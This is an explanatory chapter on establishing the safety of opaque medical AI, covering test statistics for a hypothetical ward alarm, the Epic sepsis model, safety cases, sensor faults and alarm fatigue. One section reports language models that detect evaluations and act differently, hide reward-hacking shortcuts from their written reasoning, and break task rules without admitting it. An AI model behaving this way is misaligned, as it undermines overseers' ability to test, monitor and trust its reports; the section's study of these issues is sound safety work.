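Suppose the hospital wants to show that the hypothetical alarm fails silently on fewer than 1 in 1,000 patient-days. A patient-day is one patient monitored for one day, and a silent failure is a patient-day on which the patient deteriorates without a warning. How many patient-days without a silent failure would be convincing?

If an alarm's true failure rate is *p* per patient-day and the days are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* patient-days is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The hospital wants this chance to be at most 5% for any alarm that fails at a rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse, so that a bad alarm would rarely pass by luck. Solving (1 − 0.001)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *n* of about 2,995. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, *n* is approximately 3/*p*.

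If a failure occurs, the test must run longer to support the same claim. The durations below assume a hypothetical ward of 30 patients who all wear sensors.

| Silent failures seen | Patient-days needed to show fewer than 1 in 1,000 | Time on the ward | Patient-days needed to show fewer than 1 in a million | Time on the ward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 100 days | 3 million | about 270 years |
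| 1 | 4,700 | 158 days | 4.7 million | about 430 years |
| 2 | 6,300 | 210 days | 6.3 million | about 575 years |

The hospital must choose its row before it starts. If it plans for 3,000 patient-days, sees one failure and then extends the test to 4,700, a bad alarm has a second chance to pass. An alarm that fails on exactly 1 in 1,000 patient-days would pass this two-stage test about 7.6% of the time, rather than 5%.

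A test of 3,000 patient-days is practical for one ward, but it supports a weaker claim than it seems to, because most patients don't deteriorate on most days. If deterioration occurs on 2% of patient-days, the test includes only about 60 chances for the alarm to miss one. By the same formula, no misses in 60 chances rules out a miss rate above about 3/60, or 5%. The alarm may therefore miss one deteriorating patient in 25 and still do well in the test. On a very healthy ward, where deterioration occurs on fewer than 1 in 1,000 patient-days, the test might include no deterioration at all, so an alarm that never sounds could pass.

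It is therefore better to count deteriorations than days. To show that the alarm misses fewer than 1% of them, the hospital needs about 300 deteriorations without a miss. If 2% of patients deteriorate each day, that takes about 15,000 patient-days, or 500 days on the ward. Nurses also have to keep measuring patients by hand throughout the test, because if the alarm's warnings are the only record of deteriorations, the ones it misses will not be recorded.

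The independence assumption usually fails, which weakens the evidence further. Ten days with one stable patient are nearly the same observation ten times, and 100 days in summer include no flu season. Strictly speaking, any change to the model also restarts the count, because the old results came from a different program.

Engineers faced this testing problem long before machine learning became a safety concern. Regulators wanted critical flight software to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. By the 3/*p* formula, testing for this would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) examined the alternatives and found none that worked. Testing thousands of copies at once would still take too long. Fixing errors as they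 appear and extrapolating the improvement can't establish such low failure rates either. Combining several separately written programs would help if they failed independently, but confirming independence at that level would require the same infeasible amount of testing.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by calculating how well a record without failures predicts future reliability. Suppose that before the test every failure rate seemed equally plausible. After *t* days without a failure, the chance of getting through another *s* days without one is *t*/(*t* + *s*). The invented alarm's 3,000 patient-days without a failure would thus give it only an even chance of getting through the next 3,000 without one. The hospital could be 95% sure of no failure for the next 158 patient-days, or a little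 over five days on the ward.

An assessor who has good reason to expect a low failure rate before testing can make a stronger safety claim than the test results alone would support. That reason has to come from outside the test, for example from a proof about the code or from long experience with nearly identical systems. Assessors can get some of this evidence by inspecting a readable model but little from an opaque one, which makes an opaque model's safety harder to establish.

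A hospital with a large archive can test the model faster by running it overnight on old records, and might cover three million patient-days that way. This is worth doing and may expose a bad model with little effort. But it tests only the model, not the sensors, network, screen and nurse that a real warning also depends on.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic's sepsis model is the best-known opaque medical model to have failed an outside test, though the case is now some years old and the product has since changed. Epic, the largest American supplier of electronic patient records, offered hospitals a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds adopted it. Epic reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83, but it did not disclose the details of the model, and few outsiders had checked it.

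Andrew Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. For 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019, they calculated when the model would have given a warning and compared those warnings with which patients developed sepsis. The AUC was 0.63. The results below are for a threshold within the range Epic recommended.

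| | Developed sepsis | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model gave a warning | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Model gave no warning | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of its warnings were right. It did find 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated with antibiotics in time, or 7% of all sepsis cases. A warning system is most useful for these patients, but doctors would have had to deal with warnings on 18% of all stays to find them.

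The bottom rows show that getting no warning from the model was almost no evidence that a patient was well. A patient's chance of sepsis was 6.6% before any warning and 5.4% when the model gave none. Yet people may well take the lack of a warning as reassurance, a tendency that *MDEF-AI* (Karraz and Shahin, 2026) calls AI omission trust. Karraz and Shahin point out that the resulting harm leaves hardly any trace, because the incident report will record the clinician's missed diagnosis but not the missing warning. Their argument is theoretical, and they have no data on how common the tendency is. It is consistent with the finding that mammography readers caught fewer cancers when the AI flagged nothing, and it would make an alarm that fails silently on the ward more dangerous than no alarm.

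Epic objected that the Michigan analysis did not account for the tuning a hospital should do before switching the model on. The objection is partly fair, since a different threshold would have changed the balance between missed cases and false alarms, but the AUC would have stayed the same because it doesn't depend on the threshold.

Later work suggests that the Michigan result was not an isolated case, though results varied by hospital. Lyons, Hofford and colleagues (2023) tested the model at nine hospitals in one network and found AUCs from 0.55 to 0.73. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, found that the model had largely been detecting that doctors were already worried, which likely explains why the vendor's figures had looked so good. When they counted every score up to the end of a patient's stay, the model ranked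 patients with sepsis above the others 87% of the time. This fell to 62% when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they counted only scores from before a doctor ordered a blood culture, the usual test for a suspected serious infection.

In October 2022 the news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled its sepsis model. The new version relied less on whether doctors had ordered antibiotics and used a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins. Epic also recommended that each hospital train the model on its own records before using it. The 2021 figures may therefore not apply to the version Epic sells today, but they still show that hundreds of hospitals can buy an opaque system without any of them knowing how well it works.

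### What outside validation can establish

When outsiders validate a model, the vendor cannot choose flattering records, and the model is tested on patients from somewhere new. Testing on new patients matters because models learn patterns specific to the places their training data came from. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, trained networks on X-rays from several hospital systems. In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse on X-rays from outside hospitals than on new ones from the original hospitals. Networks could also identify almost perfectly which hospital system an X-ray came from. Since some hospitals had many more pneumonia patients than others, a network could score well by recognising the hospital, without using signs of pneumonia in the lungs.

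The spread between 0.55 and 0.73 shows that success at one outside hospital does not guarantee success at the next. For a hospital, the most important test is on its own patients. It can run the hypothetical alarm silently for a few months, sending the scores to a researcher instead of the nurses' station, and compare them with what happened to the patients.

A silent run measures the model's predictions, but because nobody acts on them, it cannot show what happens when staff respond. Karraz and Shahin write that most systems with high accuracy on past records have not brought equivalent benefits in practice, and they attribute this mainly to people and organisations rather than to the technology. Once nurses respond to the alarm, its accuracy also becomes harder to measure, because when treatment prevents a patient from deteriorating, the record looks like a false alarm. To learn whether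 the alarm helps patients, the hospital has to compare outcomes on wards with and without it, ideally choosing at random which wards get it first.

### Putting the evidence into a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of aircraft, railways and nuclear plants have written them for decades. The argument starts from one main claim, divides it into smaller claims that would together establish it, and attaches evidence to each. A good safety case also records what would make each claim false.

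For the invented ward, the main claim might be that adding the alarm to the nurses' four-hourly rounds does not make a missed deterioration more likely. This claim is modest, and the hospital can check it.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | How it could still be false |
|---|---|---|
| The model rarely misses a deteriorating patient | 300 deteriorations without a miss | The patients were sicker, and easier to spot, than those on this ward |
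| It works for this hospital's patients | A silent run of several months | The ward starts admitting a different kind of patient |
| Good readings reach the model | Checks of sensors and network | A fault that produces plausible numbers |
| Nobody uses it outside the tested conditions | Software that refuses unsuitable patients | The condition that matters is one that nobody listed |
| Patients are safe when it stops working | Drills with the alarm switched off | Nurses in a drill know that it is off |

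Writing this down in a table lets critics challenge a particular row, which they cannot do with a claim like "We tested it thoroughly." Most of the rows are not about the model, so even if someone could inspect its internal workings, that would not settle whether the system is safe.

A safety case can still be worthless. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case was supposed to identify such fire hazards. Charles Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009) found the document riddled with errors, and blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for so long. The people who wrote the safety case had set out to confirm that assumption. A hospital can reduce this risk by paying someone to try to refute the safety case, and by not letting that person report to whoever bought the alarm.

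The argument also has to be kept up to date. Lipps and Sinthungu call one-time certification inadequate because systems get updates, patients change and new weaknesses come to light. Each row in the table should list who will check it again and when.

### Limits on use and a way back to manual work

A test only supports claims about the conditions it covered, so the easiest way to make an opaque system safer is often to restrict its use to those conditions. The hospital might allow the ward alarm only for adults who have had surgery, are in bed and have sensors that all work. These limits are much more effective than instructions in the manual if the software enforces them and alerts the nurse when it is not monitoring a patient.

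Limits on a system's use reduce its coverage, and they have to match the test in detail. Suppose 60 of the 3,000 clean patient-days came from patients with pacemakers. By the 3/*p* formula, these 60 days rule out only a failure rate above 5% for such patients, fifty times the rate the hospital had in mind. The hospital can either test more of these patients or exclude them, but it can't do much about conditions that nobody thought of. Developers can add a detector for unusual inputs, but the detector is usually a learned model too and needs its own test.

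The other safeguard is for nurses to go back to measuring patients themselves if the alarm fails. In theory, this solves the problem of verifying very low failure rates. Testing can't show that the alarm misses fewer than one deterioration in 10,000. But if the alarm misses 1 in 100 and the nurses' rounds independently miss 1 in 100, together they miss 1 in 10,000, and tests can verify both of the larger rates.

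The alarm and the nurse may not fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) had different people write 27 versions of a program from the same specification, then ran a million test cases through them. The versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, apparently because some cases are hard. Likewise, both the alarm and the nurse may miss a patient who gets worse slowly, with no single alarming number. In the worst case, the two together miss 1 in 100, the same as either alone.

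The alarm can also weaken the rounds. A nurse who expects a warning may postpone a visit to a patient who seems stable, and a new nurse may work with the alarm for two years without ever spotting a deteriorating patient unaided. Lipps and Sinthungu warn that human oversight can become a symbolic reassurance when people lack the authority or support to intervene. The rounds can serve as a fallback only if they continue at full frequency, staff practise without the alarm, and the ward has enough nurses on the night the alarm fails. They have to be routine because a silent failure gives staff no signal to switch to manual work.

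### Language models that suspect a test

The arithmetic above depends on the system behaving in use as it did in the test. That is a reasonable assumption for the ward alarm's model, which would give the same score for the same numbers anywhere. Hospitals considering a language model as an adviser cannot make the same assumption.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines models before their release, reported in December 2026 that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). One difficulty is that a model may be aware it is being tested. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026).

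A model may suspect that it is being tested without acting on that suspicion, and a model that does act on it doesn't always behave better. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a comparison by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI of how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from real programming work. All six heeded warnings less often in the test than in real use, by between 10 and 37 percentage points. They mentioned in their written reasoning that they might be in a test in 57% to 84% of the test cases, but in only 5% to 24% of the real ones.

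The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more than the suspicion itself. Models succeeded 61% of the time when they guessed correctly that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 23% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions and so presumably treated the warning as a trick. Hsu and Arnesen caution that the match between test cases and real ones was approximate, and six models is a small sample. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use, so the test could still rank them even though it gave the wrong success rates.

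A safety claim needs the level, however. If a model treats test cases differently from real ones, a million test cases show very precisely how it behaves in tests but not how it behaves on the ward. The 3/*p* formula then applies only to its behaviour in tests. More realistic tests help for a while, but OpenAI expects later models to detect tests that earlier ones did not. The obvious response for a hospital is to use real cases, running the model silently on actual patients and having doctors judge its advice afterwards.

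Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which could help people work around the models' opacity if the text reliably reported how the model reached its answer. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026) describes a case in which the written reasoning became less reliable. This happened in a small training run, not part of any product, that had put pressure on the written reasoning as well as on the results. At the start of the run, 11.2% of the shortcuts the model took to earn a better score went unmentioned in its reasoning, compared with 36.4% by the end.

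Over the same run, words associated with shortcuts appeared 61% less often in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was improving. In a comparable run without that pressure, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the training pressure was probably the cause. This was a single small run, so the percentages may not apply to other models, but it shows that reasoning can look cleaner while behaviour gets worse.

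Asking the model afterwards helps little. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports tests in which AISI ran five leading models 475 times each. All five sometimes broke the rules of a task to complete it, often without reasoning about this in writing. When asked, they both identified what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. AISI does not think the models were trying to deceive anyone, but that does not help a user judge whether an answer is sound.

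Developers have responded by using more than one kind of evidence. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic says that more realistic tests are useful but insufficient and that it will maintain parallel lines of argument. An outside review of OpenAI's models is structured like a safety case. As the blogger thezvi describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the firm Apollo Research will spend four months checking whether the models could secretly work against their developers. Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not reward such behaviour, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that it has not occurred during use inside the company, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

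These claims draw on different evidence, so a model that recognises tests would undermine the second but not the first. But they are not fully independent. The third claim depends on the fourth, because a clean record inside the company is reassuring only if monitors would have caught an attempt. The fourth depends on models continuing to write down what they are doing, and Google's training run is a reason to check that again for every new model.

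## Checking sensors, alarms and connected devices

The safety case for the invented ward alarm includes the claim that good readings reach the model. A fault that produces plausible but wrong numbers would make this claim false, even if the model worked perfectly. Abbott (2025) announced a fault of this kind in some of the glucose sensors it sells to people with diabetes. Because of a problem on one production line, about 3 million sensors in the United States might give falsely low glucose readings. The readers and phone apps worked normally, so they displayed wrong numbers the same way as correct ones. A person who believes a falsely low reading may eat sugar or skip insulin when their glucose is already high. The fault had possible links to seven deaths and 860 serious injuries by January 2026, according to KSAT's *Recall issued for certain glucose sensors due to potentially inaccurate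 readings* (2026).

Some connected devices also act on their own errors. Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026) describes insulin pumps that could falsely detect a blockage, sound an alarm and stop delivering insulin until the user responded. Tandem, the manufacturer, had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths by late October 2026.

Most faults on the invented ward would be less dramatic, and several would leave the screen looking normal:

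| Fault | What the nurse might see | Check that could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| A sensor drifts | A plausible number that is slightly wrong | Comparison with a reference |
| A message comes late | An old number that looks current | Age of the reading |
| Staff assign a replacement sensor to the wrong bed | Good readings from another patient | Source of the reading |
| A sensor slips | A sudden change in one vital sign | Agreement with other sensors |
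| A battery fails | The last reading, frozen | A visible signal for missing data |

### Source and age of each reading

Provenance is the record of where a reading came from and what has happened to it since. In October 2026, Newsroom America reported a software flaw in StatStrip, a hospital glucose meter, that could link a result to the wrong patient. Cedar News' *StatStrip Hospital Glucose Meter Recall Earns FDA's Most Serious Rating* (2026) points out that the reading itself was not the problem. Testing only the meter's accuracy would therefore have missed the flaw.

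Each reading on the ward should therefore include the sensor's identity, the patient's identity and the time of measurement. A sensor that loses its connection may store its readings and send them all at once when the patient comes back into range. If the server timestamps them on arrival, oxygen levels measured an hour earlier will look current.

A sensor reading can be out of date even when its timestamp is current. Wearable glucose sensors measure the fluid around cells instead of the blood, so their readings can lag behind blood glucose by as much as 15 minutes, according to WTOP's *What you should know about wearable glucose monitors in wake of recall* (2026).

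How recent a sensor reading must be depends on its use. A two-hour-old temperature may be fine for a daily chart but useless for a warning about sudden deterioration. *From Data Quality to Data Trustworthiness in AI-Driven Software-Intensive Embedded Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Olsson, 2026) defines data trustworthiness as the extent to which verifiable evidence justifies relying on data for a specific task, in a given context and at a given time.

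### Comparison with a reference

Drift is a gradual change in a sensor's error. It is hard to spot because each reading is close to the one before and within the normal range. Gopinath and colleagues describe a simulated hydraulic system in which progressive drift reduced the share of real events a model detected from 91.1% to 78.3%.

A hospital can find drift by measuring the same thing with a more dependable instrument. Nurses already take such measurements on their rounds, so the hospital only has to compare their readings with the sensors'. Wilson, Parker and colleagues (2025), in *The completeness, accuracy and impact on alerts, of wearable vital signs monitoring*, made this comparison for 48 Covid-19 patients in Manchester. Agreement was poor. Only 60% of the wearable heart rates were within 5 beats a minute of the nurse's reading, 39% of breathing rates within 3 breaths a minute, and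 33% of oxygen readings within 2 percentage points.

The researchers then calculated most of NEWS2, the readable warning score described earlier, from both sets of ward readings. The median score was 1 from the nurses' readings and 4 from the sensors'. Of the 262 sensor-based scores high enough to trigger an alert, 225 had no matching alert from the nurses' readings. A hospital that connected these sensors directly to its existing warning system would have sent nurses to many patients whose scores from the nurses' readings were too low to trigger an alert.

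The nurses' reference measurements may account for some of the disagreement. Nurses counted breaths by watching the patient, and they took temperatures in the ear while the sensor sat in the armpit. A proprietary algorithm inferred the wearable's breathing rate from variations in the heartbeat, so the data had already passed through one opaque program before they reached any warning score.

Software can correct a sensor's error if the error is constant. For example, it can add half a degree to a thermometer that always reads half a degree low. It can't correct a thermometer whose errors are scattered, sometimes high and sometimes low.

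### Agreement among sensors

The ward alarm receives some vital signs from more than one sensor. A chest patch and a finger sensor can both measure the pulse. If one reads 80 and the other 120, at least one is wrong, and a third measurement may show which. Readings of different vital signs can also be inconsistent. If a patient's skin temperature suddenly falls to 24°C while the pulse stays normal, a sensor is probably loose.

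Agreement between sensors is weaker evidence than disagreement, because sensors can share a fault. Two glucose sensors from Abbott's faulty production line might agree closely and both be wrong. Sensors that work in different ways, or at least come from different makers, are a better check on each other.

### A visible signal when data are missing

Wireless sensors lose a lot of data. *The value of Continuous Remote Monitoring in Clinical Decision Making* reports that 49% of heart-rate measurements were missing for patients who went home on the day of their weight-loss surgery. *Data availability and usability of a remote device for vital sign monitoring* compared two wearables on the same hospital patients and found that one delivered 84% of its oxygen readings and the other 48%. Gaps became more common when patients moved around. An alarm may therefore have the least data on patients who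 are out of bed, including any who collapse while walking.

Wired sensors avoid most of these losses. *Wireless skin sensors for electrocardiogram and heart rate monitoring*, a study of newborns, found that 14% of the wireless heart-rate data were missing, compared with 1% of the wired data. Most of the wireless gaps lasted less than 30 seconds. Long gaps matter more. In the Manchester study, about 12% of patients had a gap of over four hours in their heart and breathing data within the first day, which is longer than the interval between rounds on the invented ward.

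The cause of a gap in the data is often unclear. *Continuous remote monitoring of postoperative vital signs with the Biobeat patch* lists several possible causes: loose sensors, rejected signals, batteries, routers, cloud transfers and patients who wandered out of range. The researchers could only speculate because they had not monitored the data transfer. A hospital should log each step between sensor and cloud from the start.

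If software fills a gap with the last good reading, a patient who has lost a sensor looks stable. The screen should instead show the gap, the time of the last reading and whether the alarm is still computing a score. But sounding an alarm at every gap would create too many alarms. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, counted 396,011 alarms in two months at three Swedish hospitals. About 85% were technical, meaning the monitor could not get a signal, presumably because of sensor faults such as loose electrodes. The ward alarm could grey out a missing reading at once and notify a nurse only if the gap lasts, say, ten minutes.

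### Sensor fusion

Sensor fusion combines readings from several sensors into one estimate. A simple method is a weighted average that gives more precise sensors more weight. If two thermometers have typical errors of 0.1 and 0.3 degrees, the standard weights are proportional to 1/0.1² and 1/0.3², or 90% and 10%. Readings of 38.0 and 39.0 degrees then give an estimate of 38.1.

This works well if the two thermometers err independently and the engineers are right about how precise they are. But suppose the patient's temperature is really 39.0 and the more precise thermometer has drifted down by a degree. The estimate is then 0.9 degrees too low, because it gives little weight to the thermometer that is right.

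Fusion can also combine different kinds of evidence about the same event. In *A Methodology for Trustworthy IoT in Healthcare-Related Environments*, Michel, Lopes and colleagues built a phone app that detects falls with a wearable motion sensor and a microphone. The app calculates a score from 0 to 100 (0.7 × motion + 0.3 × sound) and treats any score above 20 as a possible fall. In a test with 70 staged activities, it detected 7 of 10 falls and raised 9 false alarms, mostly when people sat down, lay down or went downstairs.

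The researchers put the app's performance at 83% because it was right about 58 of the 70 activities. An app that never raised an alarm would have scored 86%, since 60 of the activities were not falls. The low threshold also limits the benefit of fusion. A strong signal from either sensor (70 for motion, 30 for sound) is enough to pass it, so the microphone can add alarms but can't cancel a false one from the motion sensor. Requiring both signals would prevent many false alarms, but the app would then miss quiet falls.

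### Trust scores between machines

Engineers also use the word "trust" for a score that one machine assigns to another. *Trust in Edge-Enabled IoT Security* (Aydin, Bahtiyar and Gür, 2026) defines trust in a device as a number from 0 to 1, calculated from evidence such as its past behaviour. A network can use these scores to route messages, control access or choose between services.

In a simple version, the receiver on the invented ward counts its good and bad exchanges with each sensor. After 98 good exchanges and 2 bad ones, a sensor's score is (98 + 1)/(100 + 2), or about 0.97. The added 1 and 2 give a device with no history a score of 0.5.

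The value of the score depends on what counts as a good exchange. If it means that a message arrived on time, in the right format and with a valid cryptographic key, a sensor that has fallen off the patient and is measuring the bed sheet can keep its score of 0.97. The key identifies the device that sent the message but can't verify the reading. Aydin and colleagues distinguish trust in a device from trust in its data, and note that earlier surveys covered only trust in devices. They describe a 2020 stunt in which Simon Weckert wheeled 99 smartphones around and made Google Maps show a traffic jam that didn't exist, although the phones were real and presumably reported their slow speed correctly.

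To judge the data, a system has to compare them with something else. In *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE*, Hallyburton and Pajic (2025) simulated city traffic in which vehicles and roadside sensors reported the objects around them. Their program estimated which objects each device should have been able to detect, lowered the device's score if its reports didn't match, and gave low-scoring devices less weight when combining the reports. It identified compromised devices with nearly 90% accuracy. The method needs sensors with overlapping views, so it would help little when a single sensor measures a patient's oxygen level.

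None of these scores measures a nurse's trust in the alarm. She never sees them, so she may distrust the alarm when every sensor on the ward scores 0.97, or trust it while the scores are falling. Displaying the scores might not help, since she could easily take 0.97 to mean that a warning has a 97% chance of being right.

### How many warnings are true

Most of an alarm's warnings can be false even if every sensor works. Suppose the invented alarm covers 1,000 patient-days and patients deteriorate on 20 of them. It detects 80% of the deteriorations and gives a false warning on 10% of the other 980 days. A stricter rule would detect 70% of the deteriorations and give a false warning on 2% of the other days.

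| Per 1,000 patient-days | Original rule | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|
| True warnings | 16 | 14 |
| False warnings | 98 | about 20 |
| Share of warnings that are true | 14% | 42% |
| Missed deteriorations | 4 | 6 |
| Share of days without a warning that hide a deterioration | 0.5% | 0.6% |

Most warnings under the original rule are false because deterioration is rare. The rule gives false warnings on only a small share of uneventful days, but there are so many of these days that the false warnings outnumber the true ones. If patients deteriorated on 100 days instead of 20, the same rule would give 80 true warnings and 90 false ones, so 47% would be true. A vendor's figures from a ward with sicker patients may therefore make the alarm look much better than it will be on this one.

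Real monitors have the same problem to varying degrees. *The Usability of Continuous Monitoring Devices With Deterioration Alerting Systems* (Pan, Dowding and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 studies from ordinary wards. Twelve reported a false-alert rate, and it was above 40% in seven of them.

On a ward of 30 patients, the original rule would produce about 21 false warnings a week and the stricter rule about four. But the stricter rule would give 14 true warnings per 1,000 patient-days instead of 16, and the two additional missed deteriorations could be two deaths. A true warning helps only if a nurse acts on it. If false warnings lead nurses to ignore more than two of the original rule's 16 true warnings, the stricter rule will do better as long as nurses act on all 14 of its true warnings. The hospital therefore needs to know how nurses respond to warnings before it can choose between the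 rules.

### How people respond to false alarms and misses

Researchers on alarms distinguish two responses, which Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler call compliance and reliance in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*. Compliance is acting when an alert sounds. Reliance, in this narrower sense, is not acting when there is no alert. In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and misses should reduce only reliance.

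*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this with 32 students, who kept a moving target under control with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge for faults. Faults occurred in 40 of 80 trials. One group worked without help, and the others had a spoken alert that was perfect, gave 32 false alarms, or missed 32 of the 40 faults.

When the alert was correct, students with the perfect system responded in 0.41 seconds and those with the miss-prone system in 0.37, so misses did not slow responses. Students whose system was prone to false alarms took 1.69 seconds, longer than the 0.91 seconds taken by the group without any alert on the same trials.

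Dixon and colleagues measured trust in silence by people's error on the joystick task before any alert had sounded, since people who distrust silence neglect the joystick to check the gauge. The average error was 182 with the miss-prone system and 243 with the false-alarm-prone one, compared with 131 or less in the other two groups. The difference between 182 and 243 could be chance. But false alarms clearly made people trust silence less, even though the system that gave them never missed a fault, which contradicts the theory.

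Each group had only about eight students, who knew in advance which kind of error to expect. The screen also showed them after every trial whether they had responded correctly. Nurses on a real ward usually learn late, if at all, that an alarm failed to sound, so they may keep assuming that no alarm means no problem long after they should have stopped.

Later evidence on false alarms is mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports a driving experiment in which participants ignored the warnings whether their reliability was high or low. It also cites simulator studies in which drivers complied with warnings about equally often despite different false-alarm rates.

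### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

Alarm fatigue is the tendency to respond slowly, or not at all, after too many alarms that needed no response. For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues looked for alarm fatigue by filming 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours, during which 5,070 alarms sounded. On the general ward, 99% of the alarms about a patient's condition required no action. The researchers then timed how long nurses outside the room took to respond to potentially critical alarms.

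| Alarms needing no action in the previous two hours, same patient | Modelled response time | Median observed time | Time until nurses had responded to 75% of alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 7.7 minutes | 9.8 minutes | 17.8 minutes |
| 30–79 | 11.5 minutes | 11.6 minutes | 22.4 minutes |
| 80 or more | 15.6 minutes | 8.3 minutes | 57.6 minutes |

The modelled times rise steadily, but the observed medians do not. Nurses still answered many alarms fairly quickly after a barrage. The most worrying result is that other alarms went unanswered for nearly an hour.

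Fatigue may not be the only explanation, because the study was too small to adjust for workload. Waiting may also be a reasonable decision if a nurse has just checked a child several times and found nothing wrong. A follow-up study, summarised in AHRQ PSNet's *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017), again found that fewer than 1% of alarms required action and that nurses took over ten minutes on average to respond.

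Better sensors would solve only part of the problem. On the ward that Bonafide and colleagues studied, 39% of the alarms correctly described the patient's condition, but only 1% required action. A correct reading of a crying baby's heart rate can still set off a useless alarm. The messages on nurses' phones didn't help them decide which alarms to answer, because they gave only the room number and the word "monitor".

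Staff seem to sort alarms by severity when they can. At the Swedish hospitals, the median time to confirm an alarm was 11 seconds for the most severe alarms and 132 seconds for less severe ones. It took 128 extra alarms an hour to slow the response to the most severe alarms by one second, but only five to slow the response to the others by the same amount.

Another remedy is to delay each alarm briefly. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* reports 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit, 87% of which lasted 30 seconds or less. A 30-second delay would have prevented most of these alarms, but it would also have delayed the alert for every real emergency.

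### Trust in AI-enabled biosensors

Biosensors take measurements from the body, and some now use AI to infer stress, pain or emotion from them. *A Conceptual Framework for User Trust in AI Biosensors* (Prahl, 2025) proposes that trust in these sensors depends on what users expect of machines, how easily they can check the result, and what the sensor replaces. Prahl assembled the framework from earlier research and did not test it, but the point about checking has some support. In a survey of more than 400 people with diabetes, 80% had moderate to great trust in AI-driven glucose monitors. In another study, employees were more willing to share their step counts and heart rate than stress scores inferred by the same wearable.

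Users can also lose trust quickly. Users of wellness trackers told interviewers that a single implausible reading, such as three hours of sleep after a full night's rest, could make them give up the device. This is probably an overreaction, but it makes sense if they have no other way to check the readings.

High trust in glucose monitors in general doesn't protect a patient against a faulty one. In an interview with WTOP, the endocrinologist Vandhna Sharma advised patients to confirm a low reading with a finger-prick test and to compare readings with how they feel. A nurse can similarly check the ward alarm's oxygen reading with another sensor, but can't check a deterioration score this way because it is a prediction.

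The nurse may also be unsure what to trust. Harwood and Garry, in *Internet of Things*, note that a connected system may have no central person or device on which users can focus their trust. If a flat battery causes the alarm to miss a deterioration, she may blame the model and start to ignore its good warnings, even though the ward only needed a better routine for changing batteries.

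## Measuring trust and reliance

A hospital can ask its nurses how much they trust an alarm, or watch what they do when it goes off. It should do both, because people don't always act as their answers suggest. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI measure it with questionnaires.

### Trust questionnaires

Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the most widely used trust questionnaire in 2000. People rate its 12 statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five express distrust: the system is deceptive, behaves in an underhanded way and will do harm, and the user is suspicious and wary of it. The other seven express trust: the user is confident in the system, can trust it and is familiar with it, and the system provides security, has integrity, and is dependable and reliable.

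Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of a single scale. Researchers who follow their scoring method subtract each distrust rating from 8, so a 6 becomes a 2, and then average all 12 ratings. Other researchers keep separate scores for the seven trust statements and the five distrust statements.

A single score can hide differences that separate trust and distrust scores would reveal. Suppose a nurse on the invented ward gives a 6 to every statement. Her single score is (7 × 6 + 5 × 2)/12, or 4.3. A second nurse gives a 4 to every trust statement and averages 3.2 on the distrust statements, which becomes 4.8 after reversal. Her single score is (7 × 4 + 5 × 4.8)/12, also 4.3. The second nurse has no strong feelings about the alarm. The first apparently thinks it is reliable and is also deeply suspicious of it, although she may have marked 6 throughout just to finish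 quickly.

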